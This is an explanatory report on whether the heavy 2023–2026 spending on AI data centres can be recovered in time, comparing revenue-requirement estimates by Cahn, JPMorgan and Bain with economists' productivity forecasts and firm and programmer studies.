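# Whether AGI investment can pay off in time, and what the doubts mean for investment and regulation

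## What is being spent, and what it would mean for AGI to pay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable mental work about as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and since 2023 they and their suppliers have spent very large sums on chips, buildings and power for this work. Investors, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the spending will pay off, and above all about whether it will pay off in time. A server that goes into service in 2026 will probably be out of date by 2032, so revenue from customers who arrive in 2035 would come too late to recover its cost.

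The definition of AGI sets a standard for ability but not for cost. Suppose all paid mental work consisted of 100 tasks of equal worth. A system that did 51 of them as well as the people who do them now would count as AGI, even if it cost more to run than those people earn. Writers on AI finance often use the term more loosely. In *AI in 2026*, for example, the venture capitalist David Cahn forecasts delays to AGI without defining it.

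### Who spends, and on what

Most of the money comes from four American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google. They are the main hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres, partly for their own products and partly to rent out. Their spending on chips, buildings and power supply is capital spending, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. For example, a $10,000 server that will run for six years is capex, while the electricity it uses is a running cost.

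Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the four companies' figures after their third-quarter results. The companies spent over $210 billion that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and together forecast spending of between $720 billion and $740 billion for all of 2026.

| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
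| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The top of Meta's planned spending range exceeds every military budget except those of the United States, China and Russia (Hong, 2026, *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year*).

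The total includes some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion third-quarter capex. At the end of 2025, ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share at roughly 75% for a slightly larger group that includes the software and cloud company Oracle. Applying that share to the October forecasts gives a rough estimate of $550 billion for AI. However, the four-company total leaves out Oracle and every smaller builder. All four companies have hinted that they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, though he wrote before the worst of the autumn's fall in AI shares.

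Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this from the earnings of their older businesses, but that is getting harder. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow. The company also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the operating cash left after capex, was about $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count.

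The other spenders have no such older businesses to support them. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, include OpenAI and Anthropic (Google DeepMind is one too, but it is part of Alphabet). Their main expense is compute, the computing capacity they use to train models and then for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Specialist data-centre firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius buy AI chips and rent them out. Oracle has entered the same business on a larger scale. It is involved in Stargate, a venture with OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. S&P Global (2025) reported that Stargate was building a data centre in Abilene, Texas, with a power demand on the order of a gigawatt.

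### Who pays whom

People and firms pay OpenAI a subscription or a fee for each use. OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Annualised, or run-rate, revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in $4.2 billion in November has a run rate of about $50 billion, regardless of what it took in during the other eleven months.

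OpenAI then pays cloud companies for compute. Google Cloud, one of the large sellers, had third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion, double that of a year earlier, and operating income of $11.1 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Some of that revenue comes from ordinary data storage and office software.

The cloud companies buy chips, most of all from Nvidia. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales, and AI cloud firms, industrial companies and other businesses for the other $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8%.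 Out of every $100 that customers paid, about $75 was therefore left for research, salaries, tax and profit. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, using machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

Parts of this chain are already very profitable. Nvidia had operating income of $77.5 billion in a single quarter, in the same season that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Nvidia's revenue is its customers' capital spending. Nvidia gets its money when it delivers the chips, while the buyers have to earn theirs back over years from people further down the chain. Whether AI pays therefore depends on which part of the chain is meant.

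Some of the spending also involves circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. If Nvidia puts $1 billion into an AI company and the company buys $1 billion of Nvidia chips, Nvidia records $1 billion of sales even though no end user has paid for anything. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) describes Nvidia as a supplier, investor and cheerleader of the AI economy. Companies have also committed to a good deal of future spending regardless of sales. Alphabet alone reported future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, as quoted by Fitzgerald.

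### What counts as a payoff

Depreciation, the yearly charge for an asset losing value over its useful life, helps explain why timing matters so much. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog essay that draws on figures up to February 2026, calculates that $175 billion of equipment with a five-year life costs its owner $35 billion a year in depreciation. With a six-year life, the charge for the same equipment falls to about $29 billion. Alphabet assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter, and between seven and 40 years for data centres, which made up the rest.

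Discounting converts future money to its value today. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere should pay no more than C / 1.10^t for a sum C due in t years. That is $62 for $100 due in five years and $39 for $100 due in ten years.

An investment in AGI pays off if investors recover what they spent, plus the return they required, within the life of the assets. If investors require a 10% return on $100 million of servers that last six years, the servers must bring in about $23 million a year after running costs. If the servers are in place but customers arrive two years late, each of the four remaining years must bring in about $38 million, or two thirds more, even though the technology is the same.

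The public argument tends to conflate three questions: whether anyone can build AGI soon (feasibility), whether AGI would add much to economic output (value), and whether today's investors would collect enough of that value before their equipment wears out or their funding ends (capture).

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others. An AI system might be able to do everything a tax adviser does, but if it costs $200 an hour in a town where advisers charge $150, it has almost no value until its price falls. The optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s was enormously useful in the end, but many of the original investors did not capture that value. Only 5% of the fibre was in use by 2001, and *AI Capex Arms Race* estimates that the network reached capacity only after a decade and several dozen bankruptcies.

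A data centre might earn back its cost from coding assistants and chatbots without AGI ever arriving. Cahn's forecast for 2026 was similar, with data centres and AGI both running late while customers adopted existing AI products faster than before. He added that a delay to AGI was a risk for the hyperscalers, because the equipment they were buying might be outdated by the time AGI arrived.

This is why much of the evidence in the dispute proves less than the people who cite it suppose. A model's solution to a famous mathematics problem is highly relevant to feasibility but only slightly relevant to capture. Likewise, weak revenue at an AI company is a poor reason to think that the technology has stalled.

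### Chronology of the doubts, 2023 to 2026

- September 2023: Cahn, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, published a first estimate of the revenue that would justify the industry's purchases of AI chips. He later raised it to $600 billion a year.
- June 2024: Jim Covello of the bank Goldman Sachs objected, in a note that *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes, that AI was a very expensive way to replace low-wage work.
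- January 2025: Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers from six years to five and gave the pace of AI development as a reason, according to the same essay.
- Late 2025: *AI Capex Arms Race* records three more doubters from these months. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceded that an AI bubble was possible. The investor Michael Burry estimated that hyperscalers would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Howard Marks, another well-known investor, published a memo with the title "Is It a Bubble?"
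- February 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that if he bought compute to suit $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save him from bankruptcy.
- March 2026: S&P Global (2026) found that market analysts could not yet connect AI investment with appreciable returns.
- October 2026: AI shares fell. The main index of chip companies lost 14% in the month to 23 October and CoreWeave more than 38%, as Khanna (2026), in *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, noted. On 29 October Alphabet had the worst trading day in its history, a fall of almost 13%, by the account of Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.
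- November 2026: American voters backed moratoriums on new data centres in the midterm elections, according to Bomey. On 19 November Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on a stock exchange and raised $81 billion, a record, in the figures of The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The next day Nvidia's shares fell 14%, and Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, reported that the US markets regulator was looking into the company's accounts.
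- 4 December 2026: News came out that OpenAI's run-rate revenue had not grown for two months and stood nearly 20% below its internal target, Xinhua reported. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, and Nvidia's dropped again after a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

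### Why the timing matters for safety and regulation

The pace of AI development depends on investment, because companies need financing for the compute they use to train frontier models. Cahn estimates that an average AI data centre takes about two years to build, so if investors stopped investing in December 2026, much of the effect on available compute would not appear until around 2028.

Expected profit also affects how willing a company is to delay a model. Many frontier AI companies have published safety commitments, which are promises to test, restrict, delay or pause a model under stated conditions. Keeping these promises can be expensive. Servers worth $6 billion with a six-year life lose about $83 million of value a month, so a company that holds a model back for three months of testing and leaves those servers idle loses about $250 million, before counting lost sales. The loss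 is smaller if the company can use the servers for something else, and larger if a rival takes its customers. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". An executive who believes that about data centres will probably also worry more about releasing a model too late than too early.

Governments face a similar choice. Officials who expect AI to bring growth and tax revenue within a few years have a reason to postpone rules that might slow it, while those who expect the boom to collapse may doubt there will be much left to regulate.

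## The case that revenue cannot catch up with the spending

The best-known argument that AI revenue will fall short is David Cahn's calculation, which he has updated three times. He starts from Nvidia's sales and works out how much the final customers would have to pay to justify those sales. Banks and consultants have asked much the same question, but they get very different answers because they make different assumptions about costs and time.

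### How Cahn reaches $1.5 trillion

Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, gives the current version of the calculation, which has three steps:

1. Take Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue for the fourth quarter, scaled up to a full year. His total implies about $375 billion.
2. Double it, because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre. This gives $750 billion.
3. Double it again, so that the cloud company and the company selling the AI product keep a combined margin of 50%. This gives $1.5 trillion.

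| Date of estimate | Nvidia's sales, at a yearly rate | Lifetime revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Cahn states the $50 billion himself; the other sales figures are his totals divided by four.

The multiplier has stayed at four, but it has to cover more than it did in 2023. In *AI's $200B Question*, Cahn assumed that every $1 of chips needed $1 of energy, and left out any margin for the cloud company. By June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, the second dollar also had to pay for buildings and backup generators. He noted that Nvidia had used the same ratio in a presentation to analysts. In the 2026 version, the second dollar covers only capital spending, so the electricity has to come out of the 50%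 margin, which the cloud company now shares.

Cahn checks his result with a second method. Most forecasts put the hyperscalers' data-centre spending for 2026 at around $750 billion, and doubling that to account for the margin also gives $1.5 trillion. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two methods count different things. Hyperscalers bought only 56% of the data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer, so the second method leaves out many of the buyers counted in the first. It also seems to include non-AI spending. The four largest companies' forecasts for *all* their capex add up to $720–740 billion, and *AI’s next act doesn’t have to choose* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026) puts the total at $791 billion with Oracle included. If only about $550 billion of the four companies' spending is for AI, the second method gives $1.1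 trillion.

Nvidia's sales have grown since July. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, or $430 billion at a yearly rate, which brings Cahn's figure to $1.7 trillion. The company expects total sales of about $130 billion in the following quarter (Oreskovic, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, 2026). After adjusting for that quarter's extra week, and assuming that data centres keep the same share of sales, Cahn's figure would be about $1.8 trillion. Nvidia also expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, which covers most of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026).

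### Lifetime revenue and yearly revenue

The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole working life, not in a single year. Fernholz (2026), in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, mistakenly reported it as Cahn's figure for AI infrastructure spending in 2026, which is twice the spending Cahn assumed. A Chinese news item, CFi.CN's *AI需赚3万亿美元回本 科技巨头现金流压力大* (2026), repeated the mistake. Cahn also gives a figure of $3 trillion, which is a running total of the revenue needed for everything bought since ChatGPT came out (the four figures in the table add up to $3.1 trillion). That total is easy to mistake for $1.5 trillion of spending doubled for the margin.

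If the chips last five years, $1.5 trillion comes to an average of $300 billion a year. That is the burden from 2026's purchases alone, and the equipment from earlier years has to earn its keep too. Suppose each year's equipment starts work the year after its purchase and lasts five years:

| Year of purchase | Lifetime revenue needed | Needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 billion | $40 billion |
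| 2024 | $600 billion | $120 billion |
| 2025 | $840 billion | $168 billion |
| 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $300 billion |
| All four | $3.1 trillion | $628 billion |

All four years' equipment would be in service in 2027, so customers would have to pay about $630 billion that year. Anthropic had a rumoured run rate of $60 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI had a run rate of about $50 billion in November, together a little over a sixth of that amount. The comparison is rough because Microsoft, Google and others also sell AI to end customers, and because OpenAI reports revenue after payments to partners while Anthropic reports it before them, as the technology analyst Evans (2026) pointed out. Adding the cloud companies' sales to AI firms would be wrong, since it would count the same money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic passes $60 of it to Google for compute, the end customer has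 still paid only $100.

If the hyperscalers spend the $1 trillion in 2027 that Fitzgerald thinks likely, then by Cahn's method, that would require another $2 trillion of lifetime revenue, or $400 billion a year. The total revenue required in 2028 would be just over $1 trillion. Fernholz cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, who says the hyperscalers expect their free cash flow to rise sharply that year.

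The revenue needed each year would keep rising for a while even if spending levelled off. If companies bought as much equipment every year as they did in 2026, customers would have to pay $630 billion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2031, when five equal batches would be in service. The revenue needed that year would, for the first time, equal what one batch must earn over its lifetime. Analysts instead expect spending to grow, with five hyperscalers spending $5.3 trillion more by 2030, after $1.1 trillion in the past five years (S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026)). Doubling the $5.3 trillion to allow for the margin gives $10.6 trillion in lifetime revenue.

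Cahn himself blurs the distinction in his early articles. In 2023 he guessed, generously, that AI might bring in about $75 billion a year, subtracted this from the $200 billion and called the difference a "$125B+ hole". In 2024 the hole became $500 billion, which implies yearly revenue of about $100 billion. But the equipment bought in 2023 and 2024 needed to bring in only $160 billion a year in total, so on his own assumptions the yearly gap was closer to $60 billion. The $500 billion figure would have been right only if spending had stayed at the 2024 level for five years. Still, his revenue guesses were very high placeholders. OpenAI, which he believed had most of the market, was taking in $3.4 billion a year at the time.

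### JPMorgan's and Bain's estimates

On 10 November 2025, JPMorgan published a research note on how companies would finance AI. Tarek Hamid led the team, according to Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). JPMorgan expected more than $5 trillion of investment over five years, with yearly funding needs growing from about $700 billion in 2026 to more than $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns*. For investors to earn 10% on this, the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, 2025). That is about $35 a month from every iPhone user, or 0.58% of the world's economic output.

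This estimate also changed when it was repeated. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized* gave the $650 billion as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments", but in the note the figure applied to all the investment forecast through 2030.

The $650 billion figure depends heavily on the words "into perpetuity". A permanent 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion of the $650 billion for electricity, salaries and replacing worn-out chips. If all the equipment lasted only five years, its owners would need about $1.3 trillion a year after running costs to earn the same 10%. Buildings last much longer than chips, so the requirement is probably between the two, but $650 billion looks too low.

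*What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reported that JPMorgan raised its investment estimate from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in June 2026 and judged that the economics were holding for now. If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would now be about $700 billion a year. The bank also expected the hyperscalers to spend $650 billion in 2026, and they have since forecast at least $70 billion more.

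The consultancy Bain estimates in *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) that the world will need up to 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and that building the data centres will cost about $500 billion a year. Based on how much cloud companies can invest over the long run relative to their revenue, Bain concludes that sustaining this spending would require $2 trillion of revenue a year.

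Bain also asked where the $2 trillion might come from. Companies could move all the computing they now do on their own premises to the cloud. They could also use AI to save about 20% of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and research, and put the savings into data centres. These two sources would cover $1.2 trillion and leave a gap of $800 billion, though Bain thought new products and scientific advances might fill some of it. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) made a broader claim, that AI companies' revenue would probably fall short by $800 billion.

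The three estimates are easier to compare as yearly revenue needed per dollar of equipment in service. For Bain's figure, the table assumes that equipment lasts five years, so that $2.5 trillion of it is in use at any time.

| Estimate | Spending | Revenue needed | Yearly revenue per $1 of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $5.1 trillion through 2030 | $650 billion a year, permanently | $0.13 |
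| Cahn | $750 billion in one year | $300 billion a year for five years | $0.40 |
| Bain | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion a year | $0.80 |

Bain's standard is six times as demanding as JPMorgan's. Bain bases its ratio on what cloud companies can sustain over many years, and companies in a building boom will naturally spend a larger share of their revenue. However, Bain's spending forecast was much too low. The four largest hyperscalers' plans for 2026 already exceed what Bain expected the whole world to need each year. At Bain's ratio, even the roughly $550 billion of those plans meant for AI would require $2.2 trillion of revenue a year.

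### What Cahn's method leaves out

Cahn calls his method "napkin math". It leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make the problem look smaller than it is.

Running costs are the most important of these. The 50% margin has to cover electricity, staff, marketing and tax as well as the investors' return. To earn 10% on $750 billion of equipment over five years, its owners need about $198 billion a year after running costs. That leaves $102 billion, about a third of the $300 billion in yearly revenue, for those costs. If running costs took half of revenue, the investors would only just get their money back.

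Cahn expects two other omissions to matter more over time. Nvidia's revenue does not include chips that other companies design, such as Google's TPUs, which Google uses in its own data centres and has begun to sell. Memory has also become much more expensive, which raises the cost of the rest of the data centre. If each $1 of Nvidia products needed $1.50 of other spending instead of $1, Nvidia's current sales would imply $2.2 trillion of lifetime revenue, compared with $1.7 trillion under the usual formula.

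Other omissions make the problem look larger than it is. Meta and Google use AI to choose advertisements and improve their existing products, and any extra money this brings in appears in their accounts as advertising revenue. Activant Capital (2026), an investor in AI companies, argues that these gains have come almost immediately. But in the October results, Google's search revenue grew by only 12%, down from 17% and 19% in the two quarters before, and Chittum reported that investors feared AI was taking business from search. If it is, some AI revenue replaces revenue that Google already had.

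Companies also use AI internally, for example to write software, which saves them money without producing any sales. At a 50% margin, saving $1 is worth as much to a company as selling $2 of AI services. Nobody has a good estimate of the total savings, but if a hyperscaler saved $10 billion a year on programming, Cahn's method would not count that return.

Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2023 that this approach was too narrow. He said AI would become part of every product that contains software, so the right comparison was with the $5 trillion that the world spent on information technology each year, as Ben's Bites' *a16z investor* reported. Nvidia's $50 billion of sales were only 1% of that. This was a good reply at the time, but Nvidia's data-centre sales are now running at $430 billion a year, nearly 9% of the same $5 trillion.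 World spending on technology has also grown since 2023, but much more slowly.

Cahn himself gives the best reason to doubt that revenue must fall short. In 2024 he asked how many AI products consumers really used apart from ChatGPT, and compared their value with that of a $15.49 Netflix subscription. By July 2026 he thought AI coding had created "a more clear path to monetizing data center CapEx", and he said everyone should be in awe of Anthropic's growth.

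The number of customers AI companies need depends on how much each will pay. To earn $300 billion a year in revenue from consumers paying $20 a month, they would need 1.25 billion subscribers. If employers paid $1,000 a month for each programmer who used AI, 25 million programmers would be enough. Employers might well pay that much, because a tool that saves a well-paid programmer a day or two of work each month covers its cost.

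## The case that AI will raise output too slowly to pay on time

Employers will not keep paying more for AI than it saves or earns them, so the gain from AI across the economy limits what AI companies can charge. Several economists expect that gain to stay small into the 2030s. Most of them accept that AI will eventually be valuable but doubt that the value will come while today's equipment still works.

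### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, under which making some tasks cheaper raises the economy's productivity by those tasks' share of output times the average saving. If haulage makes up 5% of output and its costs fall by 10%, productivity across the economy rises by 0.5%.

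Acemoglu went through the inputs in an interview for a Goldman Sachs report, *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024):

1. AI could transform 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate only 23% of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI cuts labour costs in the affected tasks by 27%, the average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service.
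4. Labour is only part of what a task costs. Acemoglu's result implies a share of about 53%.

Multiplying the four gives the gain:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity, which is the output from a given amount of labour and equipment, would therefore rise by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because many tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. GDP would rise by about 0.9%, since firms would also invest more. The published paper has a slightly higher range for GDP, 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

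These gains are small compared with the revenue that AI companies need. The two experiments measured savings before any payment for AI, so 0.66% of output is also roughly the most that firms would pay for the AI that produces them. JPMorgan's $650 billion a year is 0.58% of world output. Even if every country gained as much as the United States, AI sellers would not reach that revenue until 2034, and they would have to collect almost nine tenths of the savings to do so. The calculation leaves out personal spending on AI and what firms would pay for entirely new products.

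### How the inputs have aged

The 19.9% comes from a 2023 study in which researchers judged whether the language models of early that year, or software built on them, could halve the time a task takes. Today's models can finish programming jobs that take a person many hours, so the share of mental work they could transform must be higher. Driving, mining and most factory work have changed much less.

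The 23% is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm had to pay for a separate system for each task, such as a camera that checks a bakery's ingredients. A language model can do thousands of tasks without a new system for each one. Models are also getting cheaper to run. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year, though this does not show how much a finished job costs.

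Acemoglu's 27% excludes a third experiment, in which programmers saved 56%, because its task was unusually simple. The exclusion was reasonable in 2024, but programming has since become one of the main reasons firms buy AI. The labour share depends little on what AI can do.

Because the inputs multiply, modest errors in each add up to a large error in the result:

| Case | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
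|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Profitable share doubled | 19.9% | 46% | 27% | 1.3% |
| All three doubled | 39.8% | 46% | 54% | 5.2% |

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, used a similar method in 2024 and expected a productivity gain of 9.2%, with GDP 6.1% higher by 2034. He assumed AI would eventually automate 25% of all tasks and displaced workers would move to new and productive jobs. These two assumptions account for more than 80% of the gap between the productivity estimates. But even Briggs expected adoption to stay too low for large gains "for the next few years", which is most of the working life of a server bought in 2024.

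Acemoglu said the disagreement was mainly about timing. He thought AI might transform scientific research, but expected few if any such changes within ten years. That now looks too cautious about the research itself. Carollo and colleagues point to AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But Acemoglu also said that breakthroughs take time to have real effects, and a proof about fluids won't raise output until engineers find a use for it.

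### Covello's objection

Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, was more pessimistic than Acemoglu in the same report. He asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify about $1 trillion of planned spending. He argued that earlier technologies were cheap from the start. Amazon could undersell Barnes & Noble because it had no shops to pay for. AI companies, by contrast, were using very expensive machines to replace low-paid work. Goldman's analysts found that AI could update the historical data in their company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

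Covello also doubted that AI chip prices would fall far. Intel had made its chips cheaper because rivals such as AMD forced it to, and Nvidia had no comparable rival. If AI did save firms money, their competitors would buy the same tools, and competition would push down what they all charged customers until the extra profit was gone.

Some of Covello's 2024 argument now looks weak, including his claims that AI often failed at basic summaries and that nobody had found one transformative use for it. His point about Nvidia has held up much better, since the company's margins are still very high. The point about competition matters less to AI companies than to their customers. If every bank has to buy AI to keep up with the others, the sellers get paid even though no bank becomes more profitable.

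By June 2026 Covello thought the economics were more questionable than two years earlier. In *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a Goldman podcast, he said that business customers, AI companies and hyperscalers had yet to show returns, and that chip companies could not remain the only winners. His argument no longer depends on AI performing tasks poorly.

### Why good models may add little to output for years

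Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer an explanation in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which distinguishes invention, application and diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and households). In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an application, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

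Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, further divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, when people change how they work. Adaptation can be very slow. A law firm that bills by the hour earns less when an AI tool shortens research, so it may have to change its prices before it gains anything from the tool. Better models do little to speed up such changes.

Even the application stage is far from complete. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan pointed out that people expect software to behave the same way every time, but language models do not.

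Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, as Berkman Klein Center (2025) notes, and do not think AI's effects will be small. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. A similar delay with AI would ruin anyone who had bought servers that last six years.

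One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that they need not stay gradual. This argument has some merit, because an AI agent that can use a firm's existing software through the same screens as an employee requires much less rebuilding than the electric motor did.

Slow diffusion also holds back output more than AI revenue, at least for a while. A firm pays for its subscription while it is still learning to use AI, so AI companies can grow quickly before their customers' output rises. But customers will probably cut their spending if the gains take too long.

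### Evidence from firms and programmers

In August 2025 newspapers reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. Its researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. Estrada (2025), in the Fortune article that spread the claim, instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Neither account describes a random sample of companies.

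The test of success was strict. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report as finding that most projects had "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no traceable effect on the company's profits. A tool that saved every employee an hour a week could easily fail this test.

The 95% also includes organisations that never ran a pilot. About 60% of organisations had considered tools built for a particular task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect. So about one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded, which is not unusual for new business software. Much of the actual use was also outside official projects. Fortune (2025) reported that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought subscriptions.

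METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a much more careful study between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%, according to the abstract quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

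The trial covered only experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools. It also gives good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

METR (2026) then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

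The true gains were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

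In a survey published in May 2026, METR found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

### Use and productivity in late 2026

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from the production of goods and services to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. That jump doesn't measure how fast AI was spreading, but the rise since then is real growth. About a quarter of businesses now use AI, as *Goldman crunches the layoff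 math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December.

Most American businesses are small, and a firm with three employees counts as much in this figure as one with 10,000. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart of the same survey in which large firms seemed to be giving up AI, but their use has risen steadily since then.

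Surveys of people give higher numbers. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it every day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Though 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is more than Acemoglu's estimate for ten.

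Profits have moved little as well. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, possibly a very small one, and that share had stopped growing.

Acemoglu's model counts savings on labour, and firms report few of these. In the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) that the gains at American firms came mainly from new products and higher demand, not lower costs. If that continues, Acemoglu's method leaves out the main benefit. But the executives in the study perceived larger gains than were measured, much as METR's programmers did.

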